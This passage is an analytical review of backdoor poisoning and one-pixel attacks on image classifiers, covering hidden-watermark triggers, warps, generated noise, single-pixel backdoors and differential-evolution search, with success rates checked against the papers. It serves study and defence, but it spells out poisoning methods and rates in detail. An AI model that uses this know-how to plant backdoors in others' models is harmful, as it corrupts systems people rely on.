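Li, Li and colleagues build their trigger with two neural networks. An encoder takes an image and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and produces a nearly identical image with the string hidden in it. A decoder takes that image and predicts the string. The attacker trains both networks together on ordinary images, using a loss with one term for errors in the decoded string and three for visible differences between the original and encoded images. The encoder therefore learns to hide the string where changes to that particular image are hard to see.

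The attacker then poisons training images by encoding one fixed string in them, and later uses the same encoder to add the trigger to new images. Training the two networks took seven and a half hours on the larger of two datasets, and encoding takes about 0.2 seconds per image.

This attacker supplies only data. Li, Li and colleagues tested the attack on 200 classes of ImageNet, with 100,000 training images of 224 by 224 pixels, and on photographs of 100 celebrities. At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet and 100% on the faces. Clean accuracy was 85.5% on ImageNet and 96.5% on the faces, compared with 85.8% and 97.3% for unpoisoned models. At a 2% poisoning rate, the attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on both datasets.

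Each ImageNet class had 500 training images. Poisoning 10% of the dataset would add about 10,000 to the target class, making it about twenty times the size of any other. Even a 2% rate would add about 2,000. A defender could notice the imbalance by counting labels, without looking at any images.

The changes are also larger than those of many fixed watermarks. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, where a higher score means a smaller change. If $r$ is the root-mean-square change per colour value, then

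$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{r}.$$

The encoded ImageNet images scored 27.2, which corresponds to a typical change of about 11 levels. The largest change in each image averaged 83 levels. Li, Li and colleagues report that the images still look natural.

Li, Li and colleagues also tested how specific the triggers are by adding to each test image the pixel changes computed for a different image. The success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on the faces. They suggest that facial features are similar enough for the learned trigger to generalise. The face triggers still meet the formal definition, which requires only that triggers differ by some amount, but a trigger made for one face works on almost any other.

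Other tests suggest that the classifier responds more to the encoder's traces than to the picture's content. An encoder trained only on faces worked for poisoning ImageNet, with a success rate of 99.4%. Encoded photographs from an unrelated collection triggered the backdoors at least 99.9% of the time. An attacker can therefore prepare an encoder in advance, without access to the victim's dataset.

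### Attacks that run the victim's training

In three other well-known designs, the attacker controls the training, so their results do not show that poisoned data alone would be enough to plant a backdoor.

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use a slight warp, like uneven stretching of a picture printed on rubber. The attacker lays a coarse four-by-four grid of points over the image, draws a random shift for each point, and scales the shifts to set their average size. Interpolation between the points gives a smooth shift $m(u)$ for every position $u$. Each pixel in the warped picture takes its colour from the shifted position in the original.

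Every image gets the same warp, but the pixel changes differ because they depend on how quickly the colours vary at each place:

$$x(u + m(u)) - x(u) \approx \nabla x(u)\cdot m(u).$$

Here $\nabla x(u)$ is the local slope of the colour values. A half-pixel shift changes the values by about 50 levels at a sharp edge, where the slope is 100 levels per pixel, and by half a level in a patch of sky, where the slope is 1 level per pixel. If the edge were elsewhere in the picture, the large changes would be there instead.

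Nguyen and Tran first trained models on ordinary and warped images. These models had high clean accuracy and high attack success, but Nguyen and Tran found that they responded to small pixel artefacts left by the warping instead of the warp itself. A search for the trigger found a small set of scattered points and exposed the backdoor. To prevent this, Nguyen and Tran added a "noise mode" to the training. They applied the chosen warp to 10% of the images and gave them the target label. They applied the same warp with random disturbances to another 20% and kept the correct labels. Since both groups contained warping artefacts, the network had to learn the particular warp to tell them apart.

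With this training, the attack succeeded on 99.86% of handwritten digits, 99.55% of CIFAR-10 images and 99.33% of CelebA faces. Clean accuracy on the same three datasets, in that order, was 99.52%, 94.15% and about 79%. The choice of warp mattered little. Across eight random warps on CIFAR-10, the success rate averaged 99.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points.

Nguyen and Tran also trained models to assign each warped image to the class after its original one in the list. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.36% of the time, close to the clean accuracy of 94.43%. Clean accuracy should limit the attack's success, since the network has to recognise the original class before it can output the next one.

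Doan, Lao and colleagues, in *LIRA* (2021), don't choose a rule by hand. They train a generator network to produce the trigger while they train the classifier. For an image $x$, the generator $g_\xi$ computes a faint noise pattern, and the triggered image is

$$T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x), \qquad \|g_\xi(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.005, or 1.3 levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The classifier $f_\theta$ learns from each image in both versions, by minimising

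$$\sum_i \left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)), t)\right],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label and $t$ the target. Doan and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5. The generator's weights $\xi$ are adjusted to make the second term small, so it looks for changes to which the current classifier is sensitive, much as someone computing an adversarial example would. The classifier then learns to respond to those changes more strongly.

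Updating both networks at every step can make this process unstable, so Doan and colleagues update a working copy of the generator and swap it in only once per pass through the data. After 50 passes they freeze the generator and continue to train the classifier alone. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images matched that of ordinary training, at 99%, 94%, 99% and 58% respectively.

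Changes this small can run into trouble when someone saves the image, because rounding to whole levels turns a change of 0.4 into nothing and a change of 0.6 into 1. Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022), in *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, avoid the problem by allowing only three changes to a value: −1, 0 or +1. Their generator computes two probabilities for each place in the image, $p^-$ for lowering the value and $p^+$ for raising it. The attacker then draws a random number $n$ between 0 and 1 for that place and sets the change to

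$$\delta = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } n < p^- \\ +1 & \text{if } n > 1 - p^+ \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If $p^-$ is 0.01 and $p^+$ is 0.02, the value stays the same 97% of the time. Ordinary training can't improve the probabilities because the choice jumps between values. Zhong and colleagues therefore first train a small network to approximate the draw smoothly, then use it in place of the draw. A penalty on the number of changes keeps the changes sparse.

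On German traffic signs at 128 by 128 pixels, the attack altered 0.73% of the values, or about 360 out of 49,152. It succeeded 99.87% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 98.06% to 97.61%. On CelebA, the attack altered 2.13% of the values and succeeded 99.96% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 79.70% to 79.17%. The paper's headline figure of "less than 1%" therefore holds for the traffic signs but not for the faces. Without the sparsity penalty, the attack changed nearly half the values, but training failed to converge when the penalty was more than twice its usual starting strength.

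Changing 360 values by 1 gives such a trigger an L2 size of only about 19. With a spread of 60, an ideal filter on raw pixel values would have a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.3 and do little better than guessing. The high success rate probably depends on the generator and classifier adapting to each other during training, which doesn't happen when an attacker only contributes images.

The attack of Zhong and colleagues also makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. *DEFEAT* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that does the same but adds one noise pattern to every image. Zhao and colleagues call this trigger adaptive because they fit it to the model. They start from a clean classifier and alternate between improving the pattern and retraining the classifier. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, the attack had a 99.98% success rate on a ResNet34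 network. The network's clean accuracy was 92.25%, compared with 92.33% for the unpoisoned model.

There are results for all these attacks on the German traffic sign dataset. The figures for the hidden-message attack come from Zhong and colleagues, who repeated it. Image sizes and networks differ between the experiments.

| Trigger | What the attacker controls | Training images with the trigger | Success (chosen class) | Clean accuracy |
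|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden message, Li, Li and colleagues | Data only | 10% | 99.98% | 98.04% |
| Fixed warp, Nguyen and Tran | Data and training | 10%, plus 20% with disturbed warps | 98.78% | 98.97% |
| Generated noise, Doan and colleagues | Data and training | Every image, in both versions | 100% | 99% |
| One-level changes, Zhong and colleagues | Data and training | Every image, in both versions | 99.87% | 97.61% |
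| One optimised pattern, Zhao and colleagues | Data and training | 10% | 99.01% | 98.26% |

Some of these attacks would be easier than others to turn into plain data poisoning. The warp is a fixed operation, and the noise mode needs only extra images with correct labels, so an attacker could write both into a dataset, but that would mean altering 30% of it. The generators from Doan and colleagues and from Zhong and colleagues depend more on control of training. An attacker could train one against a substitute classifier and publish the resulting images, but the victim's network would start from different weights and would not adapt to the generator in the same way. It would also train on far fewer triggered images than a network that trains on every picture twice.

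### Every class as a target

Most of the attacks so far use one target label. An attacker who wants to choose the label later needs a separate trigger for each class, and the triggers must not interfere with one another. The one-level attack can provide such triggers when the attacker runs the training. Zhong and colleagues used a separate set of probabilities for each class and reached an average success rate of 99.79% over all 43 traffic-sign classes.

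*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this by supplying only data. It assigns each class its own combination of a small square of the image and one colour channel. A CIFAR-10 image has room for four squares of 8 by 8 pixels with gaps between them, so the three colour channels give twelve combinations for ten classes. Without the gaps, one class's trigger could move into another's square when trainers shift or rotate images, as they often do.

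Within the square, the attack uses a Fourier transform to separate the strengths of the wave patterns from their positions. It mixes features of a trigger image into the strengths but leaves the positions alone, because the positions carry most of the recognisable shapes. Neighbouring squares keep either horizontal or vertical traces, which makes them easier for the network to tell apart. Finally, the attack adjusts how strongly it alters each picture, aiming for a PSNR between 40 and 42. The pixel changes therefore depend on the picture, but their location is the same in every image poisoned for a given class, so a defender could look for it.

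Poisoning 6% of CIFAR-10, or about 300 images per class, gave an average attack success rate of 99.72% over all ten classes. Clean accuracy was 93.68%, about 0.9 points below that of the unpoisoned model. Poisoning 6% of a German traffic sign dataset gave a success rate of 99.75% and a clean accuracy of 97.55%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, poisoning 2.5% gave 99.24% and 86.74%. An earlier data-only method that Yin and colleagues ran for comparison had success rates of 60.8%, 14.0% and 11.6% on the three datasets.

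The quality score can make the trigger look weaker than it is because it averages the changes over the whole image. On CIFAR-10 the score averaged 40.8, which corresponds to a change of about 2.3 levels per value. But the attack changes only 64 of the image's 3,072 values, so the changes inside the square must typically be about 16 levels. The same calculation for the ImageNet subset gives about 90 levels, in a square that covers 0.2% of the picture.

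*IU* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) targets all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It compromises between fixed and changing triggers by giving each class its own pattern and using that pattern on every image poisoned for the class. The attacker can alter the training data and needs a publicly available classifier to compute the patterns.

Lin and colleagues first use that classifier to give each class a code of 50 binary digits, such that similar classes have similar codes. They then link classes whose codes differ in fewer than five places. If two codes differ in $d$ places, the link has the weight

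$$w = 0.1^{\,d/5},$$

so a difference of one place gives about 0.63 and a difference of four gives 0.16. A graph convolutional network, which computes each class's output partly from the classes linked to it, turns the codes into 1,000 noise patterns. Its training rewards patterns that make the public classifier choose the intended class and penalises a PSNR below 30, or a typical change of more than 8 levels. Because similar classes get related patterns, a poisoned image for one class can also help the victim's network learn the triggers of its neighbours.

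This sharing makes the most difference when very few images are poisoned. With two poisoned images per class, or 0.16% of the training set, the average success rate on a ResNet-18 network was 72.0%, compared with 0.4% for an earlier attack with visible patterns. With eight images per class, or 0.62%, the two attacks were almost equal at 93.8% and 92.9%. Clean accuracy stayed at 69.7%, the same as without poison. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 91.3% at the 0.16% poisoning rate, but the detailed results give 72.0%.

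Part of that 72% may not come from the poisoning. Lin and colleagues train the patterns to fool an unpoisoned ResNet-18, and the victim in the main experiment is also a ResNet-18, so the patterns could work as ordinary adversarial changes even without the backdoor. Testing them on an unpoisoned copy of the victim's network would show how much the backdoor adds. The patterns work less well on a vision transformer, which has a different internal structure. Their success rate there was 5.1% with two poisoned images per class and 75.4% with eight.

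## Can a single pixel serve as a trigger?

A watermark trigger spreads a small change over thousands of values, while a single-pixel backdoor changes only one pixel. The network therefore has to detect the trigger from that pixel and its surroundings. Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that a single pixel can work as a trigger, in an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

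### One bright pixel on handwritten digits

The network in the experiment has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, and two fully connected layers, which combine the filters' responses. When trained on clean data, it classifies 99.5% of the digits correctly. Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy and gave the copies a false label. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the network.

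In the main test, each attack aimed to make the network read one digit as another, such as a 7 as a 2. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 such pairs. They scored triggered images against the attacker's label, so an error means that the backdoor failed. The highest error rate was 0.09%, for 1s meant to be read as 5s. On images without the trigger, the poisoned networks' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points below the unpoisoned network's to 0.17 points above.

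Gu and colleagues also tried an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger makes the network classify each digit as the next one up. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on ordinary ones, compared with 0.50% for the unpoisoned network. They ran this attack with the single pixel and with a small pattern of bright pixels but don't state which trigger the 0.56% refers to, so it may not be a single-pixel result.

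The first layer of the network has 16 filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights. Gu and colleagues plotted these weights for the all-to-all attack and found filters that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger, for both the single-pixel and the pattern trigger. A filter can detect an isolated bright pixel if it has a large positive weight in one place and negative weights around it. On a pen stroke, where neighbouring pixels are also bright, the positive and negative contributions largely cancel. The fully connected layers have separate weights for each part of the image, so they can raise the score for the attacker's label only when the filter responds in the bottom right corner.

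Several conditions made this task easy. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor or weaken it during training. In some of the attacks, they had to change the step size or batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do. They also poisoned a large share of the training set. They report that the attack succeeds even if triggered images make up only 10% of the set, but several of the watermark attacks described earlier needed 1% or less.

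Their second experiment, on photographs of US traffic signs, used larger triggers, about the size of a Post-it note. The poisoned networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues found no dedicated filters in the first layer this time. They think this is partly because the signs, and therefore the triggers, appear at many sizes and angles. They did find groups of units in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. These units remained when Gu and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers to recognise Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs, but only 61.6% of marked ones.

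### Single pixels in colour photographs

In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) tested a single-pixel backdoor on colour photographs, which have no corner that is always dark. They used the CIFAR-10 dataset and ResNet-20, a small convolutional network. They picked a random pixel outside the background, changed it in 1,000 images, labelled those images "bird" and added them to the 50,000 clean training images, for a poisoning rate of about 2%. The change to each colour channel ranged from 0.15 to 0.40 of the full scale, or about 38 to 102 levels. They describe the success rate as "quite high" even for the weakest change, and accuracy on clean images hardly fell.

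The trigger also worked at a nearby position. More surprisingly, making the opposite change to a neighbouring pixel usually worked too. This may be because the network learned a contrast between neighbours. If two adjacent pixels both have the value 100, raising the left one by 60 makes it 60 levels brighter than the right one, and so does lowering the right one by 60.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) used trigger pixels that blend into the scene. One attack added a grey pixel to pictures of planes, where it could pass for part of a cloud, and labelled them "bird". Another added a brown pixel to pictures of cars, where it could pass for dirt, and labelled them "cat". The victim trained a ResNet on the data without the attacker's involvement.

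Tran and colleagues counted a backdoor as learned if it succeeded at least about 90% of the time. Neither pixel met this standard with 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set, but both did with 500. In the results that fit these two attacks, the success rate rose from 74.2% to 89.8% for the planes and from 83.3% to 92.0% for the cars. An unpoisoned network labelled 1.2% of the marked planes "bird" and 0.1% of the marked cars "cat", so the pixels had little effect without the poisoning. Clean accuracy stayed above 92%. The paper's headline result, a success rate above 90% from 250 poisoned images, therefore doesn't hold for these two pixels, though it does for many of the other marks tested. With a different network, VGG, 250 images were often too few for those marks as well.

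### Why a rare pixel is easier to learn

A grey pixel near the bottom of a picture is a weak signal because many clean pictures also have one there. Let $n$ be the number of poisoned images, $N$ the number of clean images from classes other than the target, and $f$ the share of those clean images that happen to contain the same signal. Leaving out clean images of the target class, the share of images with the signal that carry the attacker's label is

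$$\frac{n}{n+fN}.$$

For CIFAR-10, $N$ is 45,000. If the signal never occurs in clean images, as with the bright corner pixel on the digits, the share is 100% however few images the attacker poisons. If it occurs in 0.1% of clean images, the share is 85% with 250 poisoned images and 92% with 500. If it occurs in 2%, the share is 22% with 250 and 36% with 500. Weights that treat the signal as strong evidence for the target label would then produce errors on 900 correctly labelled images, so training would push against them. The network would have to learn a more specific signal, such as a grey pixel that differs sharply from all its neighbours.

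How well a pixel stands out also depends on its surroundings. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, changed one colour channel in each of four random pixels. They marked 1,000 pictures of cars this way and labelled them "truck". When the changes were weak, the attack's success rate varied widely from one set of pixels to the next. Xiang and colleagues suggest that some of the pixels lay in areas that are noisy in most of the pictures. Stronger changes, of about 76 levels, gave an average success rate of 97.8% over 25 trained networks.

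They compared this trigger with a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, which reached a similar 97.4%. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the chessboard had an L2 size of 0.2, while the four pixels needed 0.6. For the idealised filter described earlier, only a trigger's L2 size matters, so a chessboard and a few pixels of equal size should be equally easy to detect. The chessboard probably needed less because natural images contain little variation of that kind, as with FTrojan's fine waves.

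### Repeats with other methods

*TrojanZoo* (2020), which compares backdoor attacks on a common software platform, tested each attack with a single-pixel trigger that could reduce clean accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Most of the attacks succeeded about as often as with larger triggers, though one had a success rate of only 77.7%. The same one-pixel change often worked on almost any image in backdoored models, but no such change existed for clean models.

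However, the attackers in *TrojanZoo* supply a finished model, so they can put triggered images into every batch, the small group of images the network processes in one training step. In a test with a larger trigger, a BadNets attack succeeded 72.4% of the time this way and 59.3% of the time when the poisoned images were just mixed into the dataset, which is all a data contributor can do.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted single-pixel backdoors in ImageNet classifiers by tampering with the code that computes the loss. The altered code creates poisoned images during training, so the attacker doesn't need access to the dataset.

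Detection researchers now routinely test against single-pixel backdoors. In *Poison as a Cure* (2019), the pixel has a random colour and position, and the attacker poisons 10% of one class. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021), the attacker sets one pixel to 255 in about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes single-pixel attacks on three datasets. For Tiny-ImageNet, it uses a poisoning rate of 5% for the single pixel but 1% for a BadNets patch, which may mean the pixel needed a higher rate to work.

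Very small triggers can fail when little of the training data is poisoned. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports a test on 224-by-224-pixel images, with a poisoning rate of 0.0025% and networks that learned by matching related inputs instead of predicting class labels. A 2-by-2-pixel patch did not plant an effective backdoor, but a 4-by-4 patch began to work.

### A black pixel in chest X-rays

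Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, tested black squares of one to 16 pixels as triggers on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Their network gives a separate probability for each of 14 diseases, since a patient can have several. The attacker poisons 40% of the training images and labels each as showing only the target disease. An attack succeeds if the network's probability for that disease exceeds a threshold on a triggered image from a patient who doesn't have the disease.

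The paper also reports the AUROC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column of the table compares the network's output on triggered images with the patients' true diseases, so a low value in that column means the trigger is working. Each figure is the highest value the network reached after any pass through the training data, averaged over four training runs.

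| Trigger | Success, threshold 0.6 | Success, threshold 0.9 | AUROC, clean images | AUROC, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unpoisoned network) | 57.4% | 26.8% | 0.846 | 0.848 |
| 1 pixel | 100% | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 2 by 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 3 by 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.851 | 0.704 |
| 4 by 4 | 100% | 99.7% | 0.850 | 0.727 |

The experiment supports a reliable backdoor of nine pixels, but not of one. The perfect score for one pixel comes from whichever training pass suited the attacker best, and the attacker can't count on that pass because the victim decides when to stop training. By the same measure, even the unpoisoned network scored 57.4% at the lower threshold. The AUROC figures also suggest that the single-pixel backdoor was unstable. Its value of 0.824 for triggered images is the same as for clean ones, so after at least one pass the network apparently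 ignored the pixel. With the 3 by 3 square, the value never exceeded 0.704. The lowest success rate over all passes also rose sharply only at 3 by 3.

### Vision transformers

The networks discussed so far are convolutional. In *One Pixel is All I Need*, Deng and Zhou (2024) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network uses the same weights to convert each patch into a list of numbers, and later layers combine information across patches.

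Deng and Zhou find where such a network is most sensitive by computing gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel value changes slightly. They add up the gradients for 1,000 images, which largely removes the effect of each image's content and leaves the effect of position. The resulting sensitivity map has the same pattern in every patch, with higher values near the centre than at the edges. The pattern repeats because the network applies the same weights to every patch. The weaker edges result from training, and Deng and Zhou could train transformers with different maps.

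In one single-pixel attack, the trigger is a pixel that contrasts with its patch. In training images, the attacker chooses a random point, favouring smooth areas, and makes it black if the patch is bright and white if the patch is dark. During the attack, the attacker places the pixel at the centre of the patch where it produces the most contrast. The trigger has no fixed position or colour, so the network has to learn the contrast.

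After one pass through an ImageNet training set with 10% of the images poisoned, the model assigned the attacker's label to 98.69% of test images containing the trigger pixel. The rate was 95.39% with 1% poisoned, 90.27% with 0.5% and 87.31% with 0.2%. An unpoisoned transformer assigned that label to 0.10% of images with the same pixel. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on every image with 0.4% poisoned. Clean accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.20% to 81.20%, and in a smaller transformer from 72.47% to 79.10%. The extra training probably caused these gains, so it is hard to tell whether the poison lowered accuracy.

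Deng and Zhou also report a 100% success rate on ImageNet with a different procedure, in which an attacker with full access to the model tries different positions and values on each image until one works, typically within 1,000 attempts. This combines a backdoor with the kind of search used in a one-pixel attack. The paper gives no result for the same search on an unpoisoned transformer, so it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed to the 100%. Changing a single colour channel of one pixel, without a search, succeeded 61.21% of the time. An all-to-all attack reached 80.09%, close to the ceiling set by the clean accuracy of 80.92%.

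Deng and Zhou's study of failed attacks supports the argument about rare pixels. When the trigger was a small black or white square, many of the failures were on images where the surrounding pixels resembled the square. They suggest that the network had learned to ignore the trigger in such places from clean, correctly labelled training images with similar areas. When they added a border of the opposite colour, the attack worked on images where it had failed before.

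The ImageNet figures for transformers come only from this group. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results confirm that single-pixel backdoors are possible at this scale, but their attacker controls the training code, so the results don't confirm the success rates at low poisoning rates.

### Cropping, shifting and resizing

Trainers commonly shift CIFAR-10 images at random by adding a 4-pixel border on each side and then cutting out a random 32 by 32 window. A trigger in the corner pixel of the original image falls inside only 25 of the 81 possible windows, or 31%. A trigger at least 4 pixels from every edge is always inside the window, but it can appear in 81 different places, or twice as many if the trainer also mirrors the images.

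These changes make a fixed pixel harder to learn, because it appears less often in any one place. They can also make the finished backdoor more tolerant, because the network learns to respond to the pixel in many places. In Nwadike and colleagues' experiment, a randomly placed trigger was still effective. At the 0.6 threshold, its lowest success rate over all passes was 96.3%, compared with 99.4% for a centred trigger. At the stricter 0.9 threshold, the random position did better, with 90.2% compared with 67.4%. The other figures for the centred trigger match those for the 3 by 3 square, so this test doesn't show that a single pixel would be equally robust.

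In a vision transformer, how well a shifted trigger works depends on the direction and distance of the shift. Moving the trigger exactly 16 pixels puts it at the same place in another patch, where the same weights apply. Deng and Zhou trained a backdoor with a 4 by 4 square in one patch and found that it carried over to the matching place in other patches much better than it did in a convolutional network.

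Once the model is in use, cropping can remove the trigger completely. A system that keeps only the central 224 by 224 pixels of a 256 by 256 image discards a border 16 pixels wide, along with any trigger in the corner. If the trigger survives cropping, shrinking the image by averaging weakens it. Averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels reduces a change of 150 levels to about 38, and averaging blocks of 4 by 4 reduces it to about 9. Software that instead keeps one pixel from each block will either preserve the trigger at full strength or delete it, depending on its position. An attacker can avoid these effects by resizing the image to the network's input size before adding the pixel, but only if they know that size and the system accepts the file without changing it.

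## How can one pixel fool a classifier that was never poisoned?

A one-pixel attack needs no poisoned training data. The attacker takes a trained classifier and one image, then searches for a single pixel and a new colour for it that make the classifier mislabel the image. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) reported the first systematic tests of this attack.

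For an image $x$, a change $e$ and the classifier's probability $f_{adv}$ for the class the attacker wants, the task is

$$\max_{e}\; f_{adv}(x+e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|e\|_0 \le 1.$$

The attacker can change only one pixel but can change it by any amount, so a black pixel may become white. An attacker who would accept any wrong class can minimise the probability of the correct class.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 positions, and each pixel can take about 16.8 million colours. That gives roughly 17 billion possible changes, too many to try one by one. The attacker in these experiments can only submit images and see the probability of each class, without access to the network's internals.

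### The search, step by step

Su and colleagues used differential evolution, a general search method that keeps a set of candidate solutions and improves them by combining them. Here each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. The attacker scores each one by changing the pixel, submitting the image and recording the probability of the target class.

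In each generation, every candidate $i$ gets one challenger, called its child. The method picks three candidates $r1$, $r2$ and $r3$ at random and computes

$$x_i(g+1) = x_{r1}(g) + F\,\big(x_{r2}(g) - x_{r3}(g)\big),$$

where $g$ is the number of the generation and the scale factor $F$ is 0.5. Suppose the three candidates are (12, 20, 200, 40, 90), (16, 10, 250, 60, 30) and (8, 14, 150, 100, 50). Half the difference between the second and the third is (4, −2, 50, −20, −10). Adding this to the first gives the child (16, 18, 250, 20, 80), a strongly red pixel in column 16 and row 18.

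The child replaces its parent, candidate $i$, only if it scores better. Because each child competes only with its parent, a single good candidate can't quickly replace the others, and the search continues to explore different parts of the image. The search ends after 100 generations, or earlier if the attack has clearly succeeded.

The subtraction in the formula adjusts the size of the steps. At first the candidates are far apart, so their differences are large and the children land all over the image. As the survivors gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search becomes finer. An earlier version of the paper by Su and colleagues has a plus sign in place of the minus. This is almost certainly a misprint, since the final version has the standard minus sign and the method would work badly with a plus. In the example, a plus would give the child a red value of 400,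 which no pixel can have.

One run can take about 40,000 queries, with 400 in each of 100 generations. The average number needed to produce a successful image ranged from 12,400 to 25,600, depending on the network.

### What the success rates count

The most quoted results come from three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each network, Su and colleagues attacked 500 images from a version of the test set on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site. That version contains 300,000 images, some of them rotated, clipped, blurred or sprinkled with bad pixels. The researchers later repeated the experiment on the original test set and also attacked AlexNet, an early network for ImageNet photographs.

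| Network | Test images | Success, any wrong class | Success, chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All convolutional network | Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 68.7% | 19.8% |
| Network in Network | Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 71.7% | 23.2% |
| VGG16 | Kaggle CIFAR-10 | 63.5% | 16.5% |
| All convolutional network | Original CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 3.4% |
| Network in Network | Original CIFAR-10 | 35.2% | 4.8% |
| VGG16 | Original CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 5.6% |
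| AlexNet | ImageNet | 16.0% | – |

The figures for the original test set are the better guide to how often one pixel turns a right answer into a wrong one, because that experiment used only images the network had classified correctly. The Kaggle experiment also included images the network had misclassified and treated its prediction as the true label, so an attack that corrected a wrong answer could count as a success. The networks also had lower confidence on the altered Kaggle images, which makes an attack easier. Su and colleagues also retrained the networks with small changes for the Kaggle experiment, so the two experiments differ in more than their images.

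On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues ran nine searches per image, one for each wrong class. They counted an image as vulnerable if at least one search succeeded. The chosen-class rate is the share of all searches that succeeded. On the original test set, the share of vulnerable images and the chosen-class rate together imply that a vulnerable image could usually be pushed into only one or two of the nine wrong classes, so an attacker who needs a particular wrong class for a particular image will nearly always fail.

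The networks gave the wrong class an average probability of 68% to 79% on the Kaggle images but only 54% to 60% on the original ones, partly because the searches had different stopping rules. The search on the Kaggle images continued until the target class passed 90%, while the search on the original images stopped as soon as a wrong class overtook the correct one.

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a widely used survey, still gives the higher figures from the first version of the paper, a success rate of 70.97% and an average confidence of 97.47%. The final version gives 67.97% and 74.03% for the same averages over the three Kaggle experiments.

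The ImageNet result comes from a small sample, 105 randomly chosen images in the final paper and 150 in an earlier version. If the true success rate were 16%, the rate measured on 105 images could be about 7 percentage points higher or lower by chance. AlexNet was also a weak classifier by later standards, and it classified 57.3% of clean images correctly.

The attack can work without differential evolution. When Su and colleagues changed random pixels to random colours on the Kaggle images, they fooled the three networks on 49.7%, 41.7% and 15.6% of images, in the order of the table. It is unclear how much better differential evolution is, because the paper gives the budget for random search as 100 attempts per image in one place and 80,000 in another. If it was 100, much of the difference could come from differential evolution's larger number of queries.

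More searching may not help much either. In the earlier version of the paper, Su and colleagues ran the chosen-class attack on the original test set with 300 candidates and 50 generations, less than half the later budget, and got success rates of 3.6% to 6.0%, slightly higher than in the final version. The stopping rule also changed between the versions, so this is only a hint that the attack succeeds early on most vulnerable images and that longer searches rarely succeed on the rest.

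### Why one pixel can be enough

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. What matters to the attacker is the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$s_{\text{correct}} - s_{\text{rival}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{correct}}}{p_{\text{rival}}}.$$

If the classifier gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 1%, the gap between their logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) is about 4.6. If it gives them 60% and 40%, the gap is about 0.4. A pixel change that reduces the gap by 1 changes the answer to "dog" in the second case but not in the first. Images like the second lie close to a decision boundary, the border between images the classifier assigns to different classes.

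Several results fit this explanation. Su and colleagues found it much easier to make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog than for a car. Between two classes, the attack usually succeeded about equally often in both directions, as one would expect if images of both lay near a common border. There were exceptions, such as ships, which were often misclassified as aeroplanes, while the reverse was rare.

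The change to the pixel is also large. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, the average change per colour channel was between 123 and 145 levels. By the L2 measure, that is at least 213 to 251, about the same as changing every value in the image by 4, so the attack is extreme only in how few pixels it changes. Attacks that can change more pixels succeed much more often. Allowing three pixels raised the success rate on the all convolutional network from 68.7% to 86.5%, counting any wrong class as a success. Su and colleagues cite an earlier method that fooled Network in Network on 97.9% of images by changing 33 pixels.

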